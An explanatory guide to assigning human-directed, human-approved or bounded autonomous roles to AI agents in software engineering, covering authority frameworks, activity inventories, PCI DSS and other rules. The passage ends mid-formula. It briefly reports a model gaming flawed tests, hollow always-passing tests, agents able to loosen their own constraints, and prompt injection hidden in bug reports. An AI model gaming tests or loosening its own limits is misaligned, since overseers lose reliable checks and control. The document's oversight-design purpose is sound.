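# Human-directed, human-approved and bounded autonomous AI in software engineering

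## The three operating models and what authority means

AI systems now do much of the work of writing, checking, releasing and repairing software, and an organisation that uses them has to settle who decides what. There are roughly three ways to do this. In the *human-directed* model, an engineer makes each decision and AI suggests, drafts or explains; nothing takes effect until the engineer adopts it. In the *human-approved* model, AI plans and does the work, but a named person must approve it before it takes effect. In the *bounded autonomous* model, AI plans and completes the work within limits that people set in advance, without anyone approving each result.

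Most organisations will want all three models at once, for different *activities*. An activity is a recurring kind of engineering work, such as deploying a release or updating the outside code a program relies on.

### One bug fix, from report to release

Suppose a customer of an online shop complains that a discount code took ten per cent off twice. A support worker records the complaint in the issue tracker, a shared list of known faults and wanted features. An engineer decides to work on this fault before anything else on the list. She opens the *repository*, the shared store of the program's code and the history of every change to it, and makes a private copy to work in. She finds that two parts of the checkout code each apply the discount, and splits the repair into steps: remove one of the calculations, add a test for the double discount, and find out whether refunds use the same code.

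*Automated tests* are small programs that run the main program on known inputs and check the results. Once they pass, the engineer opens a *pull request*, a proposed change to the shared code that shows colleagues which lines differ. A colleague reads it, perhaps asks about refunds, and approves it. The engineer then *merges* the change into the shared code. Customers still get the double discount until *deployment*, when the team installs the new version on the machines that serve the shop. A bad deployment charges customers the wrong amount, which is more serious than the inconvenience to colleagues that a bad merge mostly causes. Some teams deploy automatically after every merge, so a single approval covers both.

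An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as editing files and running commands, to reach a goal. An agent can carry out every step of this repair. The three models differ in which steps the agent may take without a person's permission.

Under the human-directed model, the engineer asks AI to explain the checkout code, accepts its draft of the new test and turns down its offer to rewrite the whole discount module. Even if AI drafts nearly every line of the fix, the work is still human-directed because the engineer chose each step and put each line into the code herself. The amount of code AI wrote therefore doesn't show which model a team uses.

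Under the human-approved model, she hands the report to an agent and turns to something else. The agent diagnoses the fault, chooses the steps, edits the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request. It then waits for her to accept or reject the change. The agent has taken over diagnosis and design, but she still decides whether the fix takes effect. *Navigating the AI Autonomy Continuum*, a US Department of Defense guide for its software teams, describes implementing this model with permissions that let an agent open pull requests but not merge them. Approval can also come earlier. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, distinguishes approving each action from approving a whole plan, after which the AI makes dozens of changes without asking again.

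Under the bounded autonomous model, the bug report triggers the agent, and nobody reads the fix before it ships. People made their decisions earlier, when they set the agent's limits. The agent may edit the checkout code but has no access to the payment code, every test must pass, and the new version must go to a small share of customers first. If the fix needs a change to the payment code, the agent stops and hands the decision to a person. This is called an *escalation*.

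Human-directed and human-approved work are hard to tell apart when an agent asks permission for every action, because the engineer is also present throughout, steering the work. A reasonable test is who chooses the next step. If the agent chooses and the engineer only approves or rejects, the work is human-approved, even if she reviews every action.

### Five questions about authority

*Authority* is the right to make a decision that takes effect. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, split it into four dimensions. Their metamodel, which comes mostly from Tampere University in Finland, is a vocabulary for describing how a team works, with the same terms for human and AI participants. The dimensions are:

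- *Task execution*: performing a defined task.
- *Task decomposition*: breaking a task into sub-tasks.
- *Task initiation*: starting new tasks without an external trigger.
- *Collaboration reconfiguration*: changing who takes part, how the work flows, or which constraints apply.

If an agent starts work whenever a bug report arrives, the trigger is external, and the authority to initiate work belongs to the people who connected the agent to the issue tracker. An agent holds that authority itself if it searches error logs and identifies faults nobody has reported.

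Hasan and colleagues build five levels from the four dimensions. A passive tool (AL0) has no authority. A suggestive assistant (AL1) also has none, but it may offer material that a person must confirm before use. A delegated executor (AL2) carries out assigned tasks within set boundaries. A proactive actor (AL3) may also split up its work and start sub-tasks, while people approve critical decisions. An autonomous orchestrator (AL4) may change the collaboration itself under human supervision.

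The four dimensions leave out approval, so they aren't quite complete for assigning work, although the group calls them complete and non-redundant. The metamodel treats approval as one way a team can reach decisions, alongside voting and consensus, and as a constraint on a task, such as a rule that a person must approve any deployment. That is sensible for a descriptive vocabulary, but it means that an agent whose fix waits for an engineer and one whose fix goes straight to customers can both be rated AL2. That difference is the one a manager most needs to know about, so approval deserves its own question.

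| Question | Human-directed | Human-approved | Bounded autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries out the task? | The engineer, with AI drafts she adopts piece by piece | AI | AI |
| Who breaks it into parts? | The engineer | AI, sometimes from a plan a person has accepted | AI |
| Who starts it? | The engineer | Usually a person | A person, a trigger that people set up, or AI where the limits allow |
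| Who may change the participants, workflow and rules? | People | People | People |
| Who approves the result? | The engineer, by adopting it | A named person, before it takes effect | No person for each result; automated checks, with a person for escalated cases |

The fourth row is deliberately the same for all three models. An agent with full authority to reconfigure the collaboration could loosen its own constraints, so its limits would hold only as long as it chose not to change them. AL4 therefore falls outside all three models, at least where it covers constraints. This exclusion may weaken, however. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) describes agents that review their own results and recommend changes to the checks and guidance they work under. Morris expects teams to approve some of those recommendations automatically as their confidence grows. A team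 that does so has begun to hand over the fourth kind of authority, perhaps without noticing that it differs from the other three.

### Formal and real authority

The table records who has the right to decide, but someone else may control the decision in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic theory of how the two can differ. *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over the decision, which tends to go to whoever has the information.

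Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and a subordinate, who looks for projects to propose. (They call the subordinate the "agent", in the economist's sense of someone who acts for another.) The principal can study the options herself, and she learns what each is worth with probability *E*. The subordinate learns it with probability *e*. An informed principal picks the option she likes best. An uninformed one accepts whatever an informed subordinate recommends, because some options are bad enough that picking blindly would be worse. Her expected payoff is

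*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is her gain from her favourite option and *g*(*E*) is the cost of studying, which climbs ever more steeply. The term *α* measures how well the two sides' interests match: it is the fraction of *B* she can expect when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead.

The theory can be applied to the bug fix with invented numbers. Suppose the engineer studies one pull request in five closely enough to judge it for herself, and the agent finds a workable fix nine times in ten. The agent's choice then prevails in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of cases, and the engineer decides 20 per cent by her own judgement, even though she approved every fix that went in.

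Even a diligent reviewer may rubber-stamp, because in the model this is the best an uninformed principal can do, so long as her interests overlap at all with the subordinate's. Telling reviewers to be more careful will achieve little if careful review takes as much effort as before. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload, urgency and a subordinate having several superiors. All three are familiar in software teams, as when one engineer approves the output of many agents, a fix is needed during an outage, or three required reviewers each assume that another has read the change. Habit makes rubber-stamping more likely, and Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, names approval fatigue as the way close supervision of coding agents fails.

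The theory is about people, and parts of it apply poorly to AI agents. One of its main reasons for delegating formal authority is that subordinates work harder when nobody can overrule them, but an AI agent has no obvious equivalent of this motivation. The part about information applies well, because an agent that has read the whole repository, chosen one repair out of several and written the reviewer's summary controls most of what the reviewer knows about the decision. Park (2026) makes this argument about AI in management in *Behavioural feasible set*. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. Park adds that the vendor's training has already narrowed which recommendations the system will produce, so some of the control may lie outside the organisation. The argument about sign-off is strong, but Park's experiments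 don't test it, because they measure the narrowing of recommendations in business scenarios and not how people approve code.

Formal authority is still worth having, because its holder can always reverse a decision and can stop something that looks wrong without asking anyone. The danger is in assuming that someone with this authority also has control in practice. If an approver never learns enough to reject anything, a human-approved activity is effectively autonomous, and quite possibly lacks the boundaries people would have insisted on if they had called it autonomous.

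### Older and finer scales

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied operators who controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and introduced a ten-level scale for dividing work between a human and a computer. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes in time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the human, at level 8 it informs the human only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 the computer is fully autonomous.

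*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines its levels by the user's role rather than the agent's. It illustrates five roles using the same agent, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI). As an *operator*, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help. As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any moment. As a *consultant*, the user gives preferences and feedback when asked, while the agent leads, and may have no way to edit its output directly. As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs sign-off on a consequential action. As an *observer*, the user can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

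The names invite a mistake here. The "approver" sounds like the person in the human-approved model, but that user sees the plan only for information and is asked about exceptions. An engineer who reads every pull request before merging is more involved than that. Feng's approver sits closer to the person who receives escalations in the bounded autonomous model. The fit between the scales is approximate throughout:

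| Model | Hasan and colleagues | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-directed | AL0–AL1 | 1–4 | Operator |
| Human-approved | AL2–AL3, with approval of each result | 5 | Collaborator or consultant |
| Bounded autonomous | AL2–AL3, without it | 6–8 | Approver, sometimes observer |

Going from ten levels to three loses some distinctions. "Human-directed" covers both an AI that shows an engineer four possible repairs and one that shows her only one, though a single suggestion steers her more. The three models also have no separate category for the veto at level 6. If a team ships every fix after an hour unless somebody objects, the arrangement belongs under bounded autonomous because no named person has approved the fix, even though the team may well call it approval. Nor do the three models cover what people find out afterwards, which is mostly what the upper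 half of the old scale is about.

With the shorter scale, someone can check permission settings to see whether anything can take effect before an engineer adopts it, and whether anything can take effect before a named person approves it. Ten levels require finer judgements, and many of them may go unused in practice. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the ten-level scale to 36 data-analysis systems and found only five levels in use, with 20 of the systems at the level where the computer offers a few options. This is weak evidence for software engineering, because the review covered tools in which people and software share control, so the extreme levels were unlikely to appear. The ten-level scale also grades only how a decision is made and acted on. It leaves out who started the task or divided it up, which the five questions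 cover.

### Labels without a standard

The names of the three models are descriptive, and no standard defines them. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, contrasts this with automated driving, where regulators, manufacturers and insurers share one published set of six levels. He proposes six levels for AI agents too, but asks whether three would be enough. His three are human-controlled, bounded autonomy and broad autonomy, which divide the range differently from the three models here. OpenAI uses another division, sorting engineering work into what teams delegate, review and own.

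The word "consultant" can also refer to either the AI or the user. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the consultant is the AI, at the second of five levels, and it contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng's scheme, the consultant is the user, at the third level, and the AI leads. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts Feng's version. A policy that permits "consultant-level" agents could therefore mean agents that wait to be called on or agents that take the lead.

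"Human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are the phrases most likely to cause confusion. People commonly use them loosely, the first for something like the human-approved model and the second for something like the bounded autonomous model. The DoD guide requires human-in-the-loop review both for simple assistive tools and for agents that complete whole workflows, so its use of the phrase covers two of the three models. "On the loop" often describes a supervisor who watches and can step in, but Morris uses it for a person who repairs the specifications and checks that let faulty code through. That person may not be watching any particular run. In his usage, someone who repairs the faulty code itself is in the loop. When a supplier or colleague uses either phrase, it is safer to ask who can stop a change before it reaches customers, and whether that person sees every change.

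### Autonomy belongs to an activity in a setting

The statement "this coding tool is autonomous" is incomplete. Hasan and colleagues treat autonomy as a function of the task, the context and the collaboration pattern, but not of which AI model is used. Their example is a tool in which several AI agents work out what a planned program should do. While the group drafts requirements, the agents playing developer and quality tester only send suggestions to a third agent, which puts them at AL1. When the group ranks the requirements, the same two agents, unchanged, produce rankings that count towards the result, which puts them at AL2. This one worked example is enough to show that an agent's autonomy can change with its task, but it includes no measurement of whether the tool performed better as a result.

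Feng and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering how agents are designed. They treat autonomy as a choice developers make separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and an agent that can only call a calculator can have a great deal if it runs all day unattended. Capability does limit which levels of autonomy are sensible.

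Other properties of an action do not depend on who authorises it. A deleted database, for example, is no easier to recover because a person approved the deletion. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the system's design determines whether a person must approve an action, while the tools and the practical difficulty of rolling back determine whether anyone can undo it.

This is why a single rating for a team or product has little use. The DoD guide describes a highly experienced team that keeps cryptographic code under direct human control while coordinated agents run its deployments. It treats this as good judgement, without suggesting that the team is at an intermediate stage. Osmani similarly observes that one engineer normally works at several levels of autonomy in a day, and sometimes switches between them within a task. The shop could let an agent repair discount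 codes unattended, require an engineer's approval when the same agent works on refunds, and limit it to suggestions in the payment code.

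## Listing engineering activities and the decisions inside them

If the right level of autonomy depends on the activity and its setting, an organisation has to identify its activities before it can assign levels to them. Everyday names are too broad. "Testing" covers choosing which behaviour to test, writing the test, running it, and deciding whether a failure means that the program or the test is wrong. A company may be happy for an agent to run tests all night and still want an engineer to decide whether a failing test can be deleted. "Coding" is even broader, since it covers both correcting a spelling mistake on an internal page and introducing a new way of calculating refunds.

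*How AI Transforms Every Phase of the SDLC*, a guide from the software consultancy HatchWorks, similarly recommends that managers stop asking whether to use AI for testing and instead ask which testing activities to leave to people, which to let AI assist with, and which to automate. The sensible procedure is to list the activities and then the decisions inside each one.

### What each row holds

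Many organisations have no such record. Zeltser, who designed the Security Autonomy Matrix, a template for teams that use AI agents in security work, cites a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS. In it, 41 per cent of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, and another 39 per cent used it informally with no policy. A team without this record has to reconstruct what its agents may do from tool settings, written procedures and the memory of whoever set them up.

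Zeltser's matrix gives each workflow one row. Adapted to engineering, a row needs six entries before anyone chooses an operating model:

- *Trigger*: the event that starts the work, such as a complaint, a schedule or an alarm.
- *Decisions*: the choices someone makes between the trigger and the finished result.
- *Current decider*: whoever makes those choices now.
- *Systems touched*: the code, data and live services that the work can change or read.
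- *Evidence available*: the tests, logs and past results that would reveal a mistake.
- *Accountable person*: the one person who answers for the outcome, recorded by name and role so that the duty passes on when people change jobs.

The current decider is the hardest entry to fill in accurately. The organisation chart shows who has formal authority, but the useful entry is who or what actually decides. This may be a junior engineer whose recommendations nobody questions, or a script that somebody wrote years ago.

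The matrix also has columns for the approval point, the remaining risk and an expiry date, but these describe an assignment after someone has made it and can be filled in later. Zeltser records only workflows in which mistakes would be serious or hard to reverse. A first list of engineering work should also include harmless activities, because they are the most likely candidates for autonomy.

Zeltser's template is most helpful for splitting up an activity. It sorts an agent's actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and sets the agent's independence separately for each. For example, a single label would be wrong for part of "firewall clean-up", which deals with old rules about which traffic may enter a network. In the template's sample row, the agent on its own reads the rules and switches off any that have been unused for 90 days, but an engineer must approve each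 permanent removal.

Activities can always be split into smaller decisions, but a record with 400 rows will be out of date within a month. A workable rule is to give a decision its own row only if a different person makes it, it involves a different system, or the organisation would plausibly want a different role for AI in it.

### OpenAI's delegate, review and own

A ready-made inventory helps with the first draft. OpenAI's *Building an AI-Native Engineering Team* divides software work into seven phases and sorts the contents of each into three columns. Here they are in shortened form:

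| Phase | Delegate to agents | Review | Own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | First look at feasibility; finding the code a feature affects; flagging ambiguities | Accuracy of the findings; effort estimates; less obvious risks | Priorities, sequence and long-term direction |
| Design | Project skeletons; turning mock-ups into working components | Design conventions, accessibility, fit with existing systems | Architecture and the direction of the user experience |
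| Build | First version of well-specified features, with tests | Design choices, performance, security, subtle errors | Ambiguous requirements, changes that cut across the system, long-term upkeep |
| Test | First draft of test cases and tests | Whether the tests are genuine and agents can run them | Whether the tests match the specification and what users expect |
| Review | Initial code review, perhaps several times | Architecture, conventions, whether the change does what was asked | Final review, the merge, and the code that reaches customers |
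| Document | Summaries of files and pull requests; lists of dependencies | Overviews of core services, public technical guides, emergency procedures | Standards, and external or safety-critical documents |
| Deploy and maintain | Reading logs, spotting anomalies, proposing urgent fixes | Diagnoses and remedial steps | Unfamiliar incidents, sensitive changes to live systems, final sign-off |

The "delegate", "review" and "own" columns are layers of the same work, although they resemble the bounded autonomous, human-approved and human-directed models respectively. In the review phase, a single pull request passes through all three layers: agents check it first, a colleague then reads it with the architecture in mind, and the engineers who merge it are responsible for its effect on customers. If a manager treated the columns as alternatives and put testing under "delegate", no engineer would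 check that the agent hasn't written hollow tests that always pass, a check that OpenAI asks for.

In most phases, the three layers together amount to the human-approved model. Documentation is the clearest exception, because the guide recommends handing off low-risk summaries completely. The guide also reports that OpenAI's teams now delegate several routine jobs "entirely", including maintaining dependencies, the outside code a program relies on. It doesn't say whether a person still merges those updates, so the work could be either human-approved or bounded autonomous.

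The table helps people find decisions they could easily overlook, such as matching a test team's tests to users' expectations. It is less useful as a record because it has no place for who starts the work or which systems an agent can reach. Its advice also comes from a company that sells a coding agent, and relies on a measurement from August 2025, when leading models had a 50% chance of completing a little over two hours of continuous work. Models now handle far longer tasks, so the first column has probably grown, and the guide includes a prediction that whole features would move into it.

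### How authority varies within one organisation

The phases leave out which part of the system the work concerns, and this matters as much as the stage of work. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about how their organisations decide to trust AI in software work. Six came from safety-critical or regulated fields such as telecoms, defence and banking, three from the public sector, eight from enterprise software services and one from aviation.

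These practitioners consistently said that authority varies between stages of work within one organisation. At a firm that modernises old business software, agents work autonomously to work out how the old systems function and to help rebuild them, while people firmly control high-stakes architectural decisions. The respondent there said he didn't trust AI at all and relied on human validation, risk assessment and quality gates. At an education technology firm, AI writes much of the code and AI models review each other's output, but people again make the architectural decisions.

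AI's authority also varied with the layer of the system. An architect of driver-assistance software reported that AI had little authority over designing the whole system, moderate authority over building its components, and growing authority over *refactoring* single modules (tidying code without changing what it does). An engineer who works on underwater vehicles described similar layering. "Refactoring" is therefore still too broad an entry for that car company's list. Tidying one module and rearranging how the modules fit together belong on separate lines, even if they happen at the same stage and the same people do them.

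Two of the researchers had earlier published a five-level ladder for this kind of autonomy, but the group abandoned it because a single level per organisation hid these differences. That gives the finding some extra weight, as they had a reason to prefer the opposite result. The interviews are still weak evidence about any particular company, because each organisation had only one spokesperson. Most of the organisations were large, and the sample leans towards Northern Europe, North America and Eastern European software services. The study shows that organisations divide authority this finely, but it has no outcome data, so it doesn't show whether those that do have fewer failures.

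Bosch and colleagues also offer a reason to record the evidence available for each activity. They propose that problems arise when an agent's authority exceeds the organisation's ability to check, contain and oversee it, and that needless friction arises when that ability exceeds the agent's authority. They call this a hypothesis and haven't tested it, but one of their cases makes it plausible. At a national digital agency, about 94 per cent of development staff used generative AI daily while the agency was still writing its policies.

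### A payments company's list

A hypothetical company handles card payments for small shops, including the one whose discount code went wrong. It stores card numbers, has customers in the European Union, and lists its shares in the United States. Its engineering managers have chosen ten activities to start with.

| Activity | Trigger | Decisions inside it | Current decider | Systems touched | Evidence available |
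|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A merged change | What needs explaining; what outsiders may see | Engineer who made the change | Repository, public help pages | Readers' corrections |
| Test writing | A new feature or fault | What to test; what counts as correct; whether to delete a failing test | Engineer who made the change | Repository, test machines | Whether the test catches a known fault |
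| Dependency updates | A new version or security warning | Which updates to take; when to merge | A script for small updates, otherwise whoever has time | Repository, build tools | Automated tests, the supplier's notes |
| Bug fixes in an internal dashboard | A complaint from staff | Whether to fix it; what the right figure is | Dashboard team | Dashboard, copy of sales data | Staff notice errors within a day |
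| Refund logic | A new refund rule or a complaint | What a customer is owed; whether the code pays it | Product manager and a payments engineer | Payment service, accounts | Good tests for full refunds, few for partial ones |
| Database schema migration | A feature needs data in a new form | The new layout; what happens to old records; when to run it | Senior database engineer | Live database, including card data | Rehearsal on a copy |
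| Production deployment | A merged change | Whether to release; to how many customers; whether to go back | Release manager | All live services | Error rates after each release |
| Incident diagnosis | An alarm | The likely cause; whether to restart or isolate something | Engineer on call | Logs, live services | Whether the remedy works |
| Access permissions | A new employee, role or agent | Who gets access, to what, for how long | Security lead | Identity system | Access log, periodic review |
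| Architecture choice | A new product or an outgrown system | How to divide the system; which suppliers to depend on | Chief architect | Potentially everything | Little until years later |

A *schema* is the layout of a database, and a *migration* changes that layout while keeping the existing data. *Production* means the live systems that customers use.

The accountable person for each row is the head of the team that runs the relevant system. For access permissions, this is the head of security, and for architecture, it is the chief technology officer.

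Filling in the table has already revealed that nobody decides on small dependency updates, because a former employee left a script that merges them whenever the tests pass. The company has been running a bounded autonomous activity for two years without choosing to. The refund row also combines two decisions: what a customer is owed, which is a commercial and legal question, and whether the code pays that amount, which is an engineering one. The product manager and the engineer have each tended to assume that the other was checking the awkward cases. The managers therefore put the two decisions on separate lines.

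### Decisions that rules reserve to people

The company can't freely assign some decisions, because a law, contract or standard requires a named person to approve them. The record should mark these decisions before anyone debates autonomy. The exact wording matters, because people often cite a rule as requiring a human when it requires only that the author of a change not be its sole judge.

#### Card payments

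The most detailed text for this company is the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024), published by the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (PCI SSC). It covers every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data or could affect the security of that data. Card brands and the banks that accept payments for merchants decide who must comply with the standard, which is not itself a statute. The current version is 4.0.1, and the council was inviting comments on it in the summer of 2026, according to PCI SSC's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026).

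The standard requires custom software to be reviewed for weaknesses before release, and the review may be manual, automated or both. Stricter terms apply only to manual review. In that case, the reviewer must be a person other than the code's author who knows secure coding, and management must approve the change before release. "Management" can be anyone formally responsible for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so a manual review involves an author and two other people.

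This requirement has an odd result when an agent writes the code. If an engineer reviews the code, the company needs a second person to approve the release, but if a scanner reviews it, that clause doesn't apply. The requirement doesn't distinguish AI reviewers from older scanning tools, so an AI review could plausibly count as automated. It also leaves unclear who the "originating author" is. If an engineer told an agent what to write and then reviewed the result, a cautious company would treat her as the author and find another reviewer.

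Under a separate requirement, every change to live systems needs documented approval by "authorized parties", even if its review was automated. Each change also needs a stated reason, a note of its security impact, tests, and a way to return to a secure state. The requirement doesn't specify that a human must approve, though the accompanying guidance refers to individuals with the authority and knowledge to understand the change. The standard also separates roles between pre-production and live systems so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. Small teams may use other procedures that provide accountability, such as giving one developer separate accounts with different permissions.

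The standard's wording is firmer on access. "Authorized personnel" must approve the privileges that people hold and document the approval. Management must also confirm periodically that system accounts, the kind an agent would normally run under, still have appropriate access. However, a company may authorise the scripts on its payment page through an automated workflow.

The council has since published advice on AI that favours more human involvement. PCI SSC's *AI Principles* says an AI system shouldn't give management-level approvals because it can't accept responsibility. It also advises against automating the whole route from writing code to deploying it. However, it allows a person to give blanket approval for AI-managed security updates if a risk analysis supports it. This is compatible with the other advice because the council's "human-in-the-loop" is someone responsible for overseeing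 the whole process, who needn't inspect each change.

The council added more guidance in October 2026. Help Net Security's *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions involving cardholder data* (2026) reports that an organisation may have a person approve each task, or let AI perform authorised actions under monitoring. Monitored AI should have defined permissions, shutdown triggers and a procedure for reversing changes. If an agent can reach readable card data, the council recommends explicit human approval for any action involving that data. An agent that can reach both encrypted data and the tool for decrypting it counts as having access to readable data. The guidance is not compulsory, and PCI SSC (2026) states that the standard prevails where it differs from the guidance.

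#### Financial reporting

US rules on financial reporting are much less specific about software. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 contains no rule about who may merge code. It applies to companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, including the payments company. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting each year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also give an opinion on them.

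*Separation of duties*, the principle that nobody should be able to make a change and put it into effect unchecked, comes from the control frameworks that companies use for this assessment. The most common framework, from a body called COSO, permits alternative controls where separation isn't practical. An auditor therefore looks for an effective independent check on systems that feed the accounts, such as refund logic, which doesn't have to be a person reading every change. The chief executive and chief financial officer do have to certify the reports personally.

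That auditor could fairly ask whether one AI can independently check another. A telecoms architect interviewed by Bosch and colleagues argued that the AI that writes code and the AI that guards against its faults should be separate systems, for the same reason that developers shouldn't be the only testers of their own work. Two copies of one agent running under the same account would be hard to defend as separate systems.

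#### Safety standards

IEC 62304 covers software in medical devices. Manufacturers follow it mainly because regulators accept it as evidence that they developed the software properly. In the 2006 edition, as amended in 2015, a manufacturer may change controlled parts of the software only in response to an approved change request. The standard lets the manufacturer decide which part of the organisation performs each task and doesn't require an independent human reviewer for every change, but the manufacturer remains responsible in any case.

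ISO 26262, which covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, is stricter about human review. Carmakers generally impose it on suppliers by contract. It calls for people to confirm key safety work, and the 2018 edition sets levels of independence for these reviewers: a different person from the author, someone from outside the author's team, or, for the most dangerous functions, someone from a department with separate management and release authority. Routine code checks can rely heavily on tools if the company can justify its confidence in them.

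Neither standard applies to the payments company, but they would matter greatly if it moved into software for insulin pumps or brakes. A supplier that serves customers in both payments and safety-critical devices may need separate rows for what looks like the same activity.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is probably the rule that people most often apply too broadly. It requires providers of *high-risk* AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively in use, including by overriding or stopping them. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign competent people to oversee them. People don't generally have to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

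Writing software isn't one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, so Article 14 doesn't cover an ordinary coding agent, though it may cover the software the agent writes. If the payments company built an AI system to judge whether individuals are creditworthy, that product would generally count as high-risk, however the company had written it. A practitioner interviewed by Bosch and colleagues wouldn't discuss trust until they told him whether they meant AI used in development or AI inside the product. Any discussion of Article 14 should start with the same question. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them, so a company that may be covered should check the date.

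#### Marking the list

Companies also set their own restrictions. At one retail bank in the interview study, corporate policy required a human in the loop for all AI systems. The record should include the source of each restriction, because a board can quickly change its own policy but can't change a statute or a contract with a card brand on its own.

On the payments company's list, access permissions are the decision most clearly reserved for people, because authorised staff must approve privileges. Refund logic, schema migrations and production deployments need documented approval from an authorised party, and the company decides that this will be a person, in line with the council's advice. Where the forgotten dependency-update script changes live card systems, it does so without this approval. A signed blanket approval, backed by a risk analysis, would probably fix that without anyone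 having to read every update. The *AI Principles* allow an agent to isolate an affected machine during an attack before anyone authorises it, but other changes to live systems during an incident need the normal approval.

Documentation and test writing have no reserved decisions, at least for internal work. The dashboard may have some, because PCI DSS covers any system with unrestricted connections to systems that hold card data. If the dashboard has unrestricted access to the live database, fixing a chart on it falls under the same change rules as fixing a refund. The managers listed its data as a "copy of sales data" from memory, so someone has to check whether it connects to the live database.

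None of these rules explicitly requires a person to choose the architecture, although this was the decision the practitioners in the study were most inclined to keep for themselves.

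## Choosing a model for each activity

The payments company has now listed its activities and marked the decisions that rules reserve for people. It can choose freely for the rest, and should base each choice on seven features of the activity. One feature, how clearly people can specify the goal, mostly determines whether an engineer should direct the work herself. The other six mainly affect whether someone should approve the work after AI has done it.

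### Seven criteria

The bounded autonomous model suits actions that people can undo fully, quickly and cheaply, and the human-approved model suits permanent ones. Speed is the easiest part of *reversibility* to overlook. An engineer can revert a wrong refund rule in two minutes, but if the company has already overpaid 4,000 customers, most of the money is gone. The security template behind the company's list includes a good test, which is whether people can undo the action faster than the damage spreads. Under the template, an action also counts as a deletion if recovery depends on a saved copy, because the copy may have expired by the time someone needs it.

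A large *blast radius*, the number of systems, users or records that a mistake can affect, also favours approval over autonomy. Even an agent that only reads data can expose every record it has access to. An outsider can cause this by hiding instructions in a bug report, which is called *prompt injection*. If an activity starts from text that outsiders wrote, the agent should need approval for any action that could cause serious harm or is hard to reverse.

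*Mechanical checking* favours autonomy, provided a program can tell a good result from a bad one. A program can measure whether a page loads within a second but can't reliably judge whether the page will reassure an anxious customer. Checks that look sound can also fail. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that one model sometimes exploited flaws in its tests instead of solving the task. A passing test is also weaker evidence if the agent could have edited it.

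Human direction suits tasks whose goals are hard to state in advance. Holkeri (2026), in *Five levels of AI coding agent autonomy*, suggests that an agent can probably handle a task unwatched if someone can describe "done" in one unambiguous sentence. "Make the export button work on phones" passes this test, but "make refunds fairer" doesn't. Stronger models may not remove the difficulty. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a leading model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, though this is one person's judgement of one model. De La Cruz (2026), in *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, found a related theme in the public statements of prominent researchers and engineers, which is that stating the intent and verifying the result matter more as code gets easier to produce.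 The study analyses what people say, so it can't show whether they are right.

*Measured reliability* has to come from the same kind of task, because averages across tasks hide large differences. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents, working unaided, completed 79 per cent of the company's own research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model. They completed 35 per cent of tasks that involved launching those runs and 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. High reliability favours autonomy, and middling reliability favours approval. If reliability is very low, an engineer will usually do better to direct the work than to read repeated bad attempts.

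Holkeri's example of the middle case is an Uber system that repairs *flaky tests*, which pass or fail unpredictably when nobody has changed the code. Over six months it attempted 1,115 such tests, reproduced the fault in 798, and wrote fixes for 380, of which 197 were merged with developers' approval. About half the fixes were not merged, so Uber had good reason to keep its approval step even though nobody needs to start the work.

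Autonomy is more suitable when human review is slow or expensive, especially if changes are small and numerous or if waiting does harm, as with a security fix. Agents can themselves make review slower or more expensive. Holkeri cites the 2025 DORA report, a study of software teams, which found that heavy AI use was associated with larger pull requests and longer reviews.

Some decisions need an *accountable person* who can answer for them to a customer, an auditor or a court. This favours human approval, or human direction if that person must be able to give their own reasons. The criterion is easy to overuse, because a team leader can also answer for an autonomous activity by taking responsibility for its limits. It applies most strongly to individual decisions that someone may contest, such as closing a shopkeeper's account.

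### When approval pays for itself

Once AI can do the work, the choice between approval and autonomy is partly about cost. Let *p* be the chance that a change carries a serious fault after automated tests, *d* the share of such faults that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss if one gets through, and *c* the cost of review, including delay. Without review, the company loses *p* × *L* per change on average. Review prevents a fraction *d* of that loss, so approval pays when

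*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

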